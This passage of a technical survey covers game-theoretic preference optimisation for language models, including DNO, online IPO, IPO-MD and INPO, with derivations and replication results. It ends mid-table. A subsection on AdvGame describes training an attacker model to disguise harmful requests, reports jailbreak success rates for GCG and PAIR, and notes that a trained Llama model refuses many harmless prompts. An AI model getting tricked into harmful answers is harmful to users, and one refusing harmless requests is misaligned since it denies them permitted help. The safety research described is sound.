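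Rosset and colleagues describe the resemblance to DPO as deliberate, and present as a finding that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preferences. They also argue that the general DNO framework is broader, and that its KL term comes from the theory of repeated games, whereas DPO's derives from a method for keeping policy updates safe. The second argument does little to distinguish the two algorithms, because a term's origin doesn't affect what the optimiser does with it.

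Ranking by expected win rate, however, does differ from iterated DPO with a fixed reward. A fixed reward always puts A and C in the same order, whereas expected win rate reverses them once A has become common. This reversal prevents one response from taking all the probability when preferences are cyclic. Training with a DPO loss can preserve it as long as each round ranks the responses against the current policy.

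The experiments only partly kept this, because GPT-4-Turbo's scores may not follow the responses' win rates against the current policy. Rosset and colleagues describe Self-Rewarding Language Models, an iterated-DPO method in which the model scores its own answers, as very similar to DNO in practice. Following step 3 as written would require returning to pairwise comparisons, but the rest of the algorithm could stay the same.

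## Direct Nash Optimization in experiments and in an independent replication

Two groups have published training results for DNO-Prct. Rosset and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2024 with experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model. Tsai and colleagues ran their own version on two other models later that year and published the results in November 2026. Both groups found large gains on AlpacaEval 2.0, but their ablations give little support to the argument connecting the algorithm to the game.

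### The original study

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the responses during training, and served as both judge and opponent on AlpacaEval. Most runs used about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, split into three parts so every round had new prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent and average response lengths in characters. The length-controlled rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

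| Training | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Orca-2.5) | 10.76 | 6.99 | 1,174 |
| Supervised, on preferred responses | 11.62 | 7.96 | 1,420 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 19.49 | 18.22 | 1,884 |
| SPIN | 16.18 | 16.13 | 1,922 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.61 | 19.21 | 1,795 |
| DNO-Prct, three rounds | 22.59 | 24.97 | 2,228 |
| DNO-Prct, ten times the prompts, six rounds | 33.05 | 34.38 | 2,683 |

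The paper's headline rise from 7% to 33% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 7% is a raw win rate and the 33% is length-controlled. In the run with ten times the prompts, the length-controlled rate rose by 22 points and the raw rate by 27. Two more epochs of Orca-2.5's original supervised training would have raised the length-controlled rate to 15.90% without preference data, so about 5 of the 22 points did not require DNO. The MT-Bench score in the large run rose only from 6.88 to 6.97, after peaking at 7.42 in the second round.

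SPIN and DNO-Restrictive differ from DNO-Prct in how they build pairs. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) skips the scoring and always labels the teacher's answer as the winner. DNO-Restrictive keeps the scoring but trains only on pairs that the teacher's answer wins. Neither lets the model learn from cases where it beat the teacher, and by the third round of DNO-Prct such cases made up 64% of the new pairs. That share is somewhat inflated, because each teacher answer is compared with five of the model's responses and the required margin is smaller when the model wins. Including these pairs raised the raw win rate by 5.8 points over DNO-Restrictive, but raised the length-controlled rate by only 1.0 point.

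In another run, Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them, and trained the original model on them in a single pass. The raw win rate was about 18%, compared with 25% when training used the same pairs round by round. This suggests that training each policy on responses it has just written helps. The pooled run scored higher on MT-Bench, with 7.70 compared with 7.48 for DNO-Prct, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

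The evidence for filtering pairs by margin came from ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, not from DNO-Prct. Training on all 63,000 pairs gave a raw win rate of 9.60%, and training on only the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least one point out of ten gave 11.60%. This 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points on 805 prompts, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps.

The average response grew from 162 words before training to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. The first-round model answered a question about when the earth will run out of fresh water with two separate conclusions, a list of references and four closing notes. Rosset and colleagues considered the extra length wasted computation and wished they had a better way to control it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2% after three rounds, although the average over six reasoning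 and knowledge benchmarks rose slightly.

### The replication

Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. They replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4o in all its roles and used an older model, GPT-4-0613, as a second opponent on AlpacaEval. Because the judge and opponents differ from the standard ones, these win rates are not comparable with those of the original study.

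| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.01 | 43.04 | 61.44 | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.57 | 44.66 | 64.87 | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.32 | 48.26 | 70.18 | 3,786 |
| Mistral, before training | 6.77 | 5.47 | 18.40 | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 9.94 | 10.64 | 33.62 | 2,424 |
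| Round 2 | 13.62 | 13.45 | 38.67 | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.44 | 18.53 | 38.20 | 7,506 |

DPO on a fixed dataset reached 37.02% with Llama and 7.05% with Mistral on the length-controlled measure against GPT-4o. The trained Llama model also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (41.40%). Tsai and colleagues warn against ranking the two on that basis because GPT-4o supplied both the answers and the scores used to train the smaller model.

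The Mistral results are harder to interpret because the final responses were more than five times as long as the originals, and nobody has checked whether the length adjustment still works at such lengths. Against GPT-4-0613, the improvement stopped after the second round, and both the length-controlled and raw win rates fell slightly in the third.

A three-round run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. It also required about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the teacher's answers and half to score responses. In each round, generating responses took three to four hours, training took six to eight, and scoring took about two with many requests in parallel.

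### Other annotators, and a judge that is also the teacher

Tsai and colleagues tested whether the scores had to come from GPT-4o by replacing it with a larger open-weight model from the same family as the one in training. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as annotator, the Llama model reached 40.13%, and its length-controlled gain was 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o's scores. With Mistral Large 2 as annotator, the Mistral model reached 16.30%, and its gain was 82% of the gain with GPT-4o. It had already reached 16.40% after the first round, so the later rounds added nothing.

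These runs show that the scoring step does not need a proprietary model. The group did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so they do not establish that the whole method works without a proprietary model.

GPT-4o was the judge throughout, and it may favour models trained on its own outputs. To test for this bias, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used all three larger models as judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave the model trained on its answers a win rate about 18% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the two judges' win rates for that model. For GPT-4o and Llama, the difference was only 1% to 2%.

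The Gemini comparison suggests that part of the gain in the replication could come from sounding like GPT-4o. The size of that part is unclear because Li and colleagues used supervised training rather than preference pairs in their main experiment. The near-zero figure for GPT-4o and Llama is weak evidence that the 5-point gap between the two annotators reflects less accurate scoring by Llama more than favouritism. But the figure would also be near zero if the two judges shared a bias.

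GPT-4o judged the Llama model more favourably during training than on the benchmark. In the third round, it rated the Llama model's responses 0.26 points above its own on average. On AlpacaEval, the trained model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 416, a difference too small to show that either was better. Tsai and colleagues collected no human judgements.

### Removing one part at a time

The ablations used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a separate configuration, in which the full method scored 43.90% instead of 45.32%. Win rates in the table are against GPT-4o.

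| Version | Length-controlled | Change | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.90 | – | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 36.97 | −6.93 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Teacher always wins (as in SPIN) | 35.17 | −8.73 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins (DNO-Restrictive) | 37.98 | −5.92 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | −8.90 | 41.61 | 2,489 |

The three pair rules rank in the same order as in the original study when win rates are length-controlled, but most of the differences between them disappear in the raw win rates. Removing the teacher's answers lowered the raw win rate against GPT-4o by less than one point and raised it against GPT-4-0613 by about two.

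The length adjustment therefore produces most of the effect. It normally lowers the score of a model that writes longer answers, but in this table it adds 2.1 points to the full method and subtracts 3.9 from the version without teacher answers, whose responses are half as long. The reason could be responses that run on until they are truncated. If these lose their comparisons, the regression associates length with losing and raises the model's score to correct for it. Tsai and colleagues did not test this, though in their main Llama run about 5% of responses came close to the generation limit.

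The result for earlier pairs is firmer. The run that dropped them started from a supervised checkpoint, so it should be compared with a run that started from the same checkpoint and kept them. Dropping the pairs lowered the length-controlled measure by 9.9 points and the raw one by 3.5, and both measures also fell against GPT-4-0613. Old pairs do harm when their rankings are out of date, so their benefit here weakly suggests that few rankings had reversed, as expected when the annotator scores every response on the same rubric.

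All of these numbers come from single runs. Tsai's group tested the margin in another pipeline, where the version with the standard margin of 2 scored 37.72%. The full method in the table uses the same margin but scored 6.2 points higher. Differences in the code or variation between runs must account for this gap, which is nearly as large as the effect of removing the teacher's answers. The ablations are suggestive at best until someone repeats the runs.

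### Why the margin mattered so little

The filter on score margins justifies replacing DNO's soft target with 1, so the theory predicts that the minimum margin matters. Tsai and colleagues varied it from 1 to 5.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average winner's score | Average loser's score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72 |
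| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13 |

The win rates span only 2.4 points, but the number of pairs falls by a factor of 82 from the first row to the last. At a batch size of 32, the 1,815 pairs in the last row fill only 57 batches. A wider margin could have made each pair more useful, but the loss of data could have cancelled the benefit. The sweep also has no unfiltered run.

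A result about DPO offers another explanation. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when winners and losers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. With DNO-Prct's reference policy and coefficient, it is proportional to

π_t(y)·(π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/η̃).

Suppose the losers are already poor and a stricter filter makes them worse. This changes π_l mainly among responses that are almost never winners. The ratio is close to zero there anyway, so the best policy hardly moves. Better winners, by contrast, shift probability directly towards better responses. (If no response appears as both a winner and a loser, the ratio is zero or infinite, so the formula gives a direction and no stopping point.)

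Experiments by Pan and colleagues support this. Changing the quality of the losers made little difference to DPO, while improving the winners consistently helped, even when the gap between winner and loser stayed the same. In the margin sweep, the winners' average score stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, and only the losers got worse.

Very small margins can still hurt performance. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct did clearly worse with pairs whose winner and loser had rewards two and one standard deviations above the mean than with pairs that had a wider gap. Losers about two standard deviations below the mean gave better results than the lowest-scoring responses available. The replication never tested gaps as narrow as those in the worst-performing pairs, since even with a minimum margin of 1 its average gap was about two points out of six.

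None of this tests the rescaling argument itself, because the coefficient η̃ stayed at 0.1 in every run.

### What the teacher contributes

The game needs only the policy's own responses and an oracle to compare them, but DNO-Prct also uses a teacher's answers. If those answers account for much of the improvement, DNO-Prct partly distills a stronger model.

This is plausible because the pair rule requires a winner to score at least 5. Without a teacher, a prompt produces no pairs unless one of the model's own responses scores that high. In the first round, the Llama model's responses averaged 3.28, while GPT-4o's averaged 4.86. The teacher therefore supplies winners for many prompts that the model cannot yet answer well, where the benefit should be greatest according to the analysis by Pan and colleagues.

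Studies of other training set-ups also favour using outside responses, provided they do not always win. *AIR* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures of its own and other models' responses, keeping the distribution of margins the same. Pairing each outside response with one of the model's own scored 2.56 points higher than using only the model's own responses, and 1.38 higher than using only outside ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tested the DNO-Restrictive rule, which requires the winner to come from a stronger outside model and discards pairs in which that model scored lower. This worked less well than letting the highest-scoring response win regardless of its source.

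The number of samples per prompt also had little effect in the replication. With one, three, five and seven of the model's own responses, the length-controlled rates were 44.90%, 45.96%, 43.90% and 44.15%. In the one-sample run, each pair consisted of the model's response and the teacher's answer, so no pair compared two of the model's own responses, and a single sample cannot be used to estimate a win rate against the current policy. The model was therefore learning from comparisons with a fixed, stronger opponent, without self-play in the sense of the game, yet it matched the full method with less than a tenth of the pairs.

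Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences, the main reason for using a game. Rosset and colleagues did not test this either. A Nash policy has to win at least half the time against every rival, but both groups measured win rates only against one or two fixed OpenAI models.

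## Online IPO: one comparison per pair is enough

DNO-Prct trains only on which response in each pair won, so its loss no longer has a point at which training should stop. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) also needs only one comparison per pair, but its loss has a finite minimum. If both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the same policy, this minimum is at exactly the same point as it would be if the loss used the true win rates.

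### A lead of fixed size

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO for a fixed dataset whose responses come from some policy μ. The aim is to beat μ without moving far from the reference model, so the method maximises P(π ≻ μ) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref). Let w(y) be the win rate of y against μ, and let s(y) be the log-ratio log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/τ). This has the same form as the target update, with the reference model in place of the current policy and τ in place of η. For any two responses y and y' it therefore satisfies

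s(y) − s(y') = (w(y) − w(y'))/τ.

One could fit this equation by regression, as REBEL does, but that requires win rates. The IPO loss uses only the names of the winner y_w and the loser y_l:

( s(y_w) − s(y_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

The target for s(y_w) − s(y_l) is 1/(2τ) for every pair, whether the winner would win 51% or 99% of such comparisons. Expanding the square and multiplying by τ gives −(s(y_w) − s(y_l)) + τ·(s(y_w) − s(y_l))², plus a constant. The first term pushes the two responses apart with constant force, and the second pulls them back with a force that grows with the gap, so the two balance when the gap is 1/(2τ).

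DPO has no such balance when one response always wins, so the gap grows without limit, as in DNO-Prct. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a uniform μ, IPO instead gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 when τ is 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses with one verdict per pair. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every τ they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large.

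### Why one verdict can replace a win rate

Although a lead of 1/(2τ) is the wrong target for almost any individual pair, the targets are correct in combination under conditions that can be derived algebraically.

Let y and y' be responses drawn from μ, and let v be +1 if the oracle prefers y and −1 if it prefers y'. We write s and s' for s(y) and s(y'), and w and w' for w(y) and w(y'). The IPO loss is then (s − s' − v/(2τ))², whichever response wins.

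1. Expand the square. The result is (s − s')² − v·(s − s')/τ + 1/(4τ²), because v² is always 1. The verdict matters only through the middle term, the *cross term*.
2. Split its average: E[v·(s − s')] = E[v·s] − E[v·s']. Exchanging the two responses reverses the sign of v. Both responses come from the same distribution, so E[v·s'] = −E[v·s], and the total is 2·E[v·s].
3. Hold y fixed and average over y'. **Independence matters here.** Because the choice of y does not affect y', the opponent is a fresh draw from μ, and the average of v is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.
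4. Substitute this to get 2·E[s·(2w − 1)] = 4·E[s·(w − 1/2)]. The average of w is 1/2, since μ playing itself wins half the time, so this equals 4·Cov(s, w), where Cov is the covariance.

The cross term in the IPO loss therefore averages −(4/τ)·Cov(s, w).

Now take the loss with exact win rates, (s − s' − (w − w')/τ)². Its cross term averages −(2/τ)·E[(s − s')·(w − w')]. Multiplying out gives E[s·w] + E[s'·w'] − E[s·w'] − E[s'·w]. Independence enters a second time, because it makes each of the last two averages equal to E[s]·E[w]. The sum is then 2·Cov(s, w), and the cross term again averages −(4/τ)·Cov(s, w). The two losses share their first term as well, so they differ only by a constant that does not depend on π. Both can be written as

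2·Var(s − w/τ) + constant,

which is smallest when s(y) − w(y)/τ is the same for every response that μ can produce. That is the policy IPO set out to find.

The worked example shows this averaging when μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For each pair, the table compares the average IPO target, (P − 1/2)/τ, with the gap at the minimum. Both columns are multiplied by τ.

| Pair | Average target from verdicts | Gap at the minimum |
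|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| B minus C | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| C minus A | 0.20 | −0.07 |

Gaps around a loop must add up to zero, but the targets in the first column add up to 0.9, so no policy can meet them all. Minimizing the squared loss gives a compromise, which equals the difference in expected win rates when each pair appears as often as two independent draws would produce it.

Other sampling schemes give other compromises. If the dataset contained no comparisons of A with C, the policy could meet the remaining two targets exactly, and A would lead C by 0.7/τ, ten times the correct 0.07/τ. REBEL's regression onto win rates avoids this dependence on how the pairs were sampled, but it needs a third response and a second verdict per pair, which IPO does not.

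Like REBEL's loss, the IPO loss has a unique minimum only if the pairs cover all the responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if μ gives some response zero probability, the loss determines the ratios between the other responses' probabilities but not that response's probability.

### Letting the policy be its own opponent

Offline IPO finds a policy that does well against μ but may not do well against other policies. Suppose response X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y always beats Z. If μ is uniform, X has a win rate of 0.53 and Y has 0.65, so IPO favours Y even though X beats it. X overtakes Y only when Z makes up less than a tenth of the samples. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no single sampling distribution avoids this kind of reversal for all preferences. But for any given preferences in which one response beats all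 the others, there is a sampling distribution under which IPO gives that response the highest probability.

The current policy is a natural candidate, since training makes it produce losing responses less often. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues proposed *online IPO*, which keeps the loss and the reference model but samples both responses from the policy being trained. When the oracle is a model that outputs probabilities, they average the loss over the two possible verdicts, weighted by probability, which removes the noise from sampling a single verdict.

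The win rate w(y) is now the expected win rate against π itself. The update treats the sampled responses as fixed data and differentiates only the log-ratios, a device known as a *stop-gradient*. Differentiating 2·Var(s − w/τ) in this way gives

−(4/τ)·E[ (w(y) − τ·s(y) − c)·∇log π(y) ],

where c is the average of w − τ·s over the samples. Since the samples come from π, the average of ∇log π(y) is zero and c drops out.

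In self-play, the policy climbs the gradient of P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π‖π_ref), where π' is a copy of π that the update holds fixed. That gradient is E[(w(y) − τ·s(y))·∇log π(y)]. A descent step on the online IPO loss therefore moves the parameters, on average, in exactly the direction of self-play, with a length 4/τ times as great. (Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/τ because their proof leaves out the cases in which the second response wins.)

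The individual estimates differ. The online IPO gradient passes through both responses, so it is the average of two self-play estimates from the same pair, one for each response. Averaging two equally noisy estimates never increases the variance, and at least halves it if the estimates are not positively correlated. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition on the policy and the preferences that guarantees this reduction.

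If each response's probability can vary freely, the average gradient vanishes only when w(y) − τ·s(y) is the same for all responses, which means

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/τ), with w(y) measured against π.

The right-hand side is the best reply to π in the penalised game. A policy that is its own best reply is an equilibrium, and this game has only one. So the game's Nash policy is the only possible fixed point of online IPO, even though the loss is not defined in terms of a game.

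### A fixed point, not the bottom of a bowl

The Nash policy is a fixed point of online IPO because it minimises the loss computed on its own samples. Calandriello and colleagues call it the minimiser of the online IPO objective, but online IPO does not minimise a single function, since each change to the policy changes the samples and therefore the loss.

Removing the stop-gradient would give a single function, but with a different minimum. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference model, a preference of 0.9 for the first response and τ = 0.1, the first response's log-ratio exceeds the second's by 4 at the Nash policy. If the update also accounted for the policy's effect on the samples, this gap would settle at about 1.35, and the first response would have a probability of 79% instead of 98%. This happens because a pair of identical responses always has a loss of 1/(4τ²), while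 a pair of different responses can have less. Keeping both responses common, which makes identical pairs rarer, could therefore lower the average loss regardless of which response was better. Ordinary training code applies the stop-gradient automatically, because gradients do not pass through the sampling of text.

Training can fail to reach the Nash policy even though it is the only fixed point. Chen, He and colleagues study an extreme version in which each round fully minimises the IPO loss on responses from the previous policy. Their example has three responses in a cycle, where each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. If τ is below a/√3, the policy oscillates around the equilibrium without converging. When each response beats the next 90% of the time, a is 0.4 and the threshold is about 0.23. Their general theorem guarantees convergence in this game once τ exceeds about 0.35.

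Small steps on fresh samples avoid the overshoot. In the same game, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, sufficiently small steps converge from any starting point near the equilibrium, however small τ is. INPO, the next method, adds a second anchor, which makes it safer to solve each step more fully. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) keeps the single steps but splits each into two updates. The first produces a provisional policy. The second starts again from the original policy and uses win rates against the provisional one. EGPO has a convergence guarantee for its latest policy, and its practical version uses the online IPO loss.

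### The logistic loss settles elsewhere

Since DPO and IPO train on the same verdicts, online DPO might be expected to find the same policy. Two responses are enough to show that it does not. Let P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 0.9. Whatever the current policy, y₁'s expected win rate exceeds y₂'s by 0.4, because replacing y₂ with y₁ improves the chance of winning by 0.4 against either opponent. The Nash policy therefore has

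s(y₁) − s(y₂) = 0.4/τ.

The DPO loss is smallest when the policy's predicted preference, σ(τ·[s(y₁) − s(y₂)]), equals the observed 0.9. This happens when s(y₁) − s(y₂) is log(0.9/0.1)/τ, or about 2.2/τ. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the Nash policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.60 and online DPO gives it 0.90. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the two methods give different policies in every game with two responses unless the oracle is indifferent between them.

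Both answers are valid. Any preference strictly between 0 and 1 for a single pair fits the Bradley-Terry model, and here the reward gap is log 9, about 2.2. Online DPO finds the policy that RLHF would find with that reward. The same holds for any number of responses. If P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')) for every pair, then the policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) predicts each preference exactly. Every pair's contribution to the gradient is then zero on average for any sampling distribution, including the policy's own. So under Bradley-Terry preferences online DPO keeps the usual reward-maximising solution, while online IPO maximises a different quantity. Reward gaps can be arbitrarily large, but win rates differ by at most 1, so any two log-ratios differ by at most 1/τ under the Nash policy.

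When no reward fits, online DPO comes to rest where the policy's implied rewards reproduce every response's expected win rate:

w(y) = average over y' from π of σ(τ·[s(y) − s(y')]).

This condition is close to the Nash condition when all the win rates are near one half. The sigmoid is then nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, so the condition is approximately that of online IPO with a penalty coefficient of τ/4. (For a symmetric cycle with a uniform reference, both methods give each response a probability of one third.) Much of the difference is therefore in scale, and in the summarisation experiment described later the best coefficient was 1 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO. But no single rescaling removes the difference, because the ratio of the two gaps for one pair is about 4 when P is near 0.5, 5.5 when P is 0.9 and 9.4 when P is 0.99. Online DPO gives extra weight to near-certain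 preferences, which are the hardest to estimate from a few verdicts.

### Sampling from a mixture

Nash-MD plays the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model. Calandriello and colleagues apply this idea to IPO in *IPO-MD*, which draws both responses from the mixture, proportional to π(y)^(1−β)·π_ref(y)^β. At β = 0 this is online IPO. The two responses are independent draws from one distribution, so one comparison per pair is still enough, but w(y) is now the win rate against the mixture.

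At the fixed point, the trained policy is the best reply to the mixture:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/τ).

Raising this to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β shows that the mixture is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp((1 − β)·w(y)/τ). The mixture is therefore the Nash policy of a game with a larger penalty coefficient, τ/(1 − β). With β = 0.125, this coefficient is about 14% larger. In the two-response example, the trained policy has a gap of 0.4/τ, while the mixture has a gap of 0.35/τ. Someone who wants the equilibrium would have to deploy the mixture.

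Nash-MD's policy gradient has the same fixed point as IPO-MD but follows a different path, because it updates responses drawn from the policy, while IPO-MD updates responses drawn from the mixture. As with SPPO's old samples, the baseline in IPO-MD matters whenever β is above 0, because the average of ∇log π over samples from the mixture is no longer zero. Calandriello and colleagues treat this average as zero in their published gradient formula for IPO-MD, which overlooks the mixture's normalising constant. The pairwise loss needs no separate baseline, because comparing two responses subtracts the correct average automatically.

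Calandriello and colleagues sample from the mixture approximately, one token at a time, as Munos and colleagues did for Nash-MD. At each position, they run both models on the text so far, average the logarithms of their next-token probabilities with weights 1 − β and β, and normalise the result, which requires summing only over the possible next tokens.

The result only approximates the intended mixture because each position has its own normalising constant, which is 1 when the models agree about the next token and smaller when they disagree. Dividing by this constant gives extra probability to texts with positions where the models disagree. The identity for single verdicts still holds, since it is true for any sampling distribution, and the fixed point is still a best reply to whatever policy produced the samples. However, the link to an exact equilibrium with penalty τ/(1 − β) becomes approximate.

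### Training an attacker and a defender

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) uses IPO-MD to make a model harder to trick into harmful answers. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at once, an *attacker* and a *defender*. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, keeping its meaning but trying to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The defender then answers the rewritten request.

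For each request, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two answers to each prompt that keeps the request's meaning. A language model judge picks the better answer in each pair. For a harmful request, this is the answer that better steers the user towards safe, related information. For a harmless request, it is the more helpful answer. The judge then compares the two prompts by the answers they drew, using the opposite criterion. A prompt that changed the request's meaning loses automatically. The players' objectives are not exact opposites, because an attacker trained only to make the defender fail could succeed by provoking gibberish.

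The IPO-MD version sets up two preference games. In one, two versions of the defender answer the same prompt, and in the other, two versions of the attacker rewrite the same request. The inference software could not sample from a token-by-token mixture, so Paulus and colleagues generated responses with a moving average of each model's past weights, an alternative Munos and colleagues had also suggested. This changes the theory because the average trails the current model and is not anchored to the reference. If training settles, the average and the current model become identical, and each game has the fixed point of online IPO, without the larger penalty.

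Paulus and colleagues' main method uses the DPO loss with the same moving averages. The table compares the two losses. The first two result columns give the percentage of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer on two benchmarks, and the third gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Loss | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
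|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (original) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IPO | 4.7 | 7.8 | 91.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (original) | 25.0 | 58.6 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IPO | 9.6 | 6.3 | 78.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 7.4 | 6.4 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

Both losses made the models much safer without reducing their helpfulness on Arena-Hard, although the Llama model began refusing many harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute those refusals to a weaker attacker that produced too narrow a range of disguised harmless requests. The gains were smaller against GCG, an attack that uses the defender's gradients to search for unreadable strings of tokens. GCG's success rate against the IPO-trained Qwen model fell from 61.6% to 30.0%, while the rate for PAIR, which writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0%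 to 8.4%.

How the responses were generated mattered more than the choice between the squared and the logistic loss, which made little consistent difference. In a test with the DPO loss, sampling from the current models instead of the moving averages made the defender clearly less safe, even though online IPO matches self-play only when it samples from the current policy.

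## Iterative Nash Policy Optimization: two anchors in one squared loss

Online IPO has to sample new responses from the policy before every gradient step. INPO uses the same kind of single-verdict loss but samples a large batch once per round and trains on it for many steps. To limit how far the policy moves as these samples become outdated, the loss ties the new policy to both the reference model and the policy that generated the batch.

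### From the best reply to a damped step

In the penalised game, the obvious update is the best reply to the current policy π_t, meaning the policy π that maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref). This best reply is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(w_t(y)/τ), and it can be far from π_t when τ is small. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the worked example. The best reply to the reference model gives A 90% of the probability. The best reply to that policy gives C 95%, and the next gives B more than 99%. The penalty does little to prevent these swings, because at τ = 0.05 a lead of 0.22 in win rate over another response multiplies the odds between them by about 80.

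Zhang and colleagues use mirror descent instead. It replaces the payoff with a linear approximation around π_t and adds a penalty, η·KL(π‖π_t), for leaving the current policy. The linear approximation gives each response a fixed score,

w_t(y) − τ·log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)),

so a response loses credit if the current policy already produces it more often than the reference model does. As with the target update, the solution multiplies π_t(y) by the exponential of the score divided by η. Collecting the powers of each policy gives

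π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(w_t(y)/η)·π_ref(y)^(τ/η)·π_t(y)^(1−τ/η).

The last two factors form a geometric mixture of the reference model and the current policy. When η is at least τ, the same update is the exact maximiser of

P(π ≻ π_t) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref) − (η − τ)·KL(π‖π_t).

The two anchors have a total weight of η, which sets the step size, and τ determines how much of that weight goes to the reference model.

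If the policy stops changing, π_{t+1} equals π_t, so η drops out and the formula reduces to online IPO's fixed point, the Nash policy of the penalised game. The current-policy anchor therefore affects only how the policy reaches that point, while the reference anchor also affects which point it reaches. Zhang and colleagues use both anchors because staying near π_t keeps the updates stable and staying near π_ref makes it harder for the policy to exploit the oracle's mistakes.

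INPO starts from π_1 = π_ref, so in the first round the two anchors are the same policy and τ has no effect. With η = 0.5, the first step raises A from 0.5 to 0.577, as in the worked example. In the second round, the ordinary target update would raise A to 0.626. With τ = η/3, INPO raises it only to 0.605, because a third of the anchoring weight is on π_ref, where A is 0.5.

Nash-MD uses the same geometric mixture, but as the opponent, so it has to sample from it. INPO uses π_t as the opponent and samples from that instead. The mixture enters the loss only through the log-probabilities of responses already sampled from the policy, which a network can compute exactly.

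### The three-part log-ratio

For two responses to one prompt, define

h(π, y, y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − (τ/η)·log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1 − τ/η)·log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')].

The three parts measure how strongly the new policy, the reference model and the current policy favour y over y'. Putting the update for π_{t+1} into the first part cancels both powers and leaves

h(π_{t+1}, y, y') = (w_t(y) − w_t(y'))/η.

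The normalising constant is the same for y and y', so it cancels as well. One could now fit h to the difference in win rates, as REBEL does. INPO instead asks the oracle for one verdict on the pair, labels the responses y_w and y_l, and minimises

( h(π, y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η) )².

Because h is the difference between a term for y and the same term for y', the single-verdict identity behind online IPO also applies here, with η in place of τ. If both responses are drawn independently from π_t, the two losses differ only by a constant and have the same minimiser.

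We can check this by hand in the worked example. With τ = 0 and η = 0.5, h is the difference between two log-ratios, and every winner has a target lead of 1. The average targets and the gaps under the target update are the figures from the online IPO example divided by η. The last column of the table is the difference between each pair's average target and its gap, multiplied by the probability that two draws from π_t produce that pair.

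| Pair | Average target from verdicts | Gap under the target update | Shortfall | Frequency of the pair | Shortfall × frequency |
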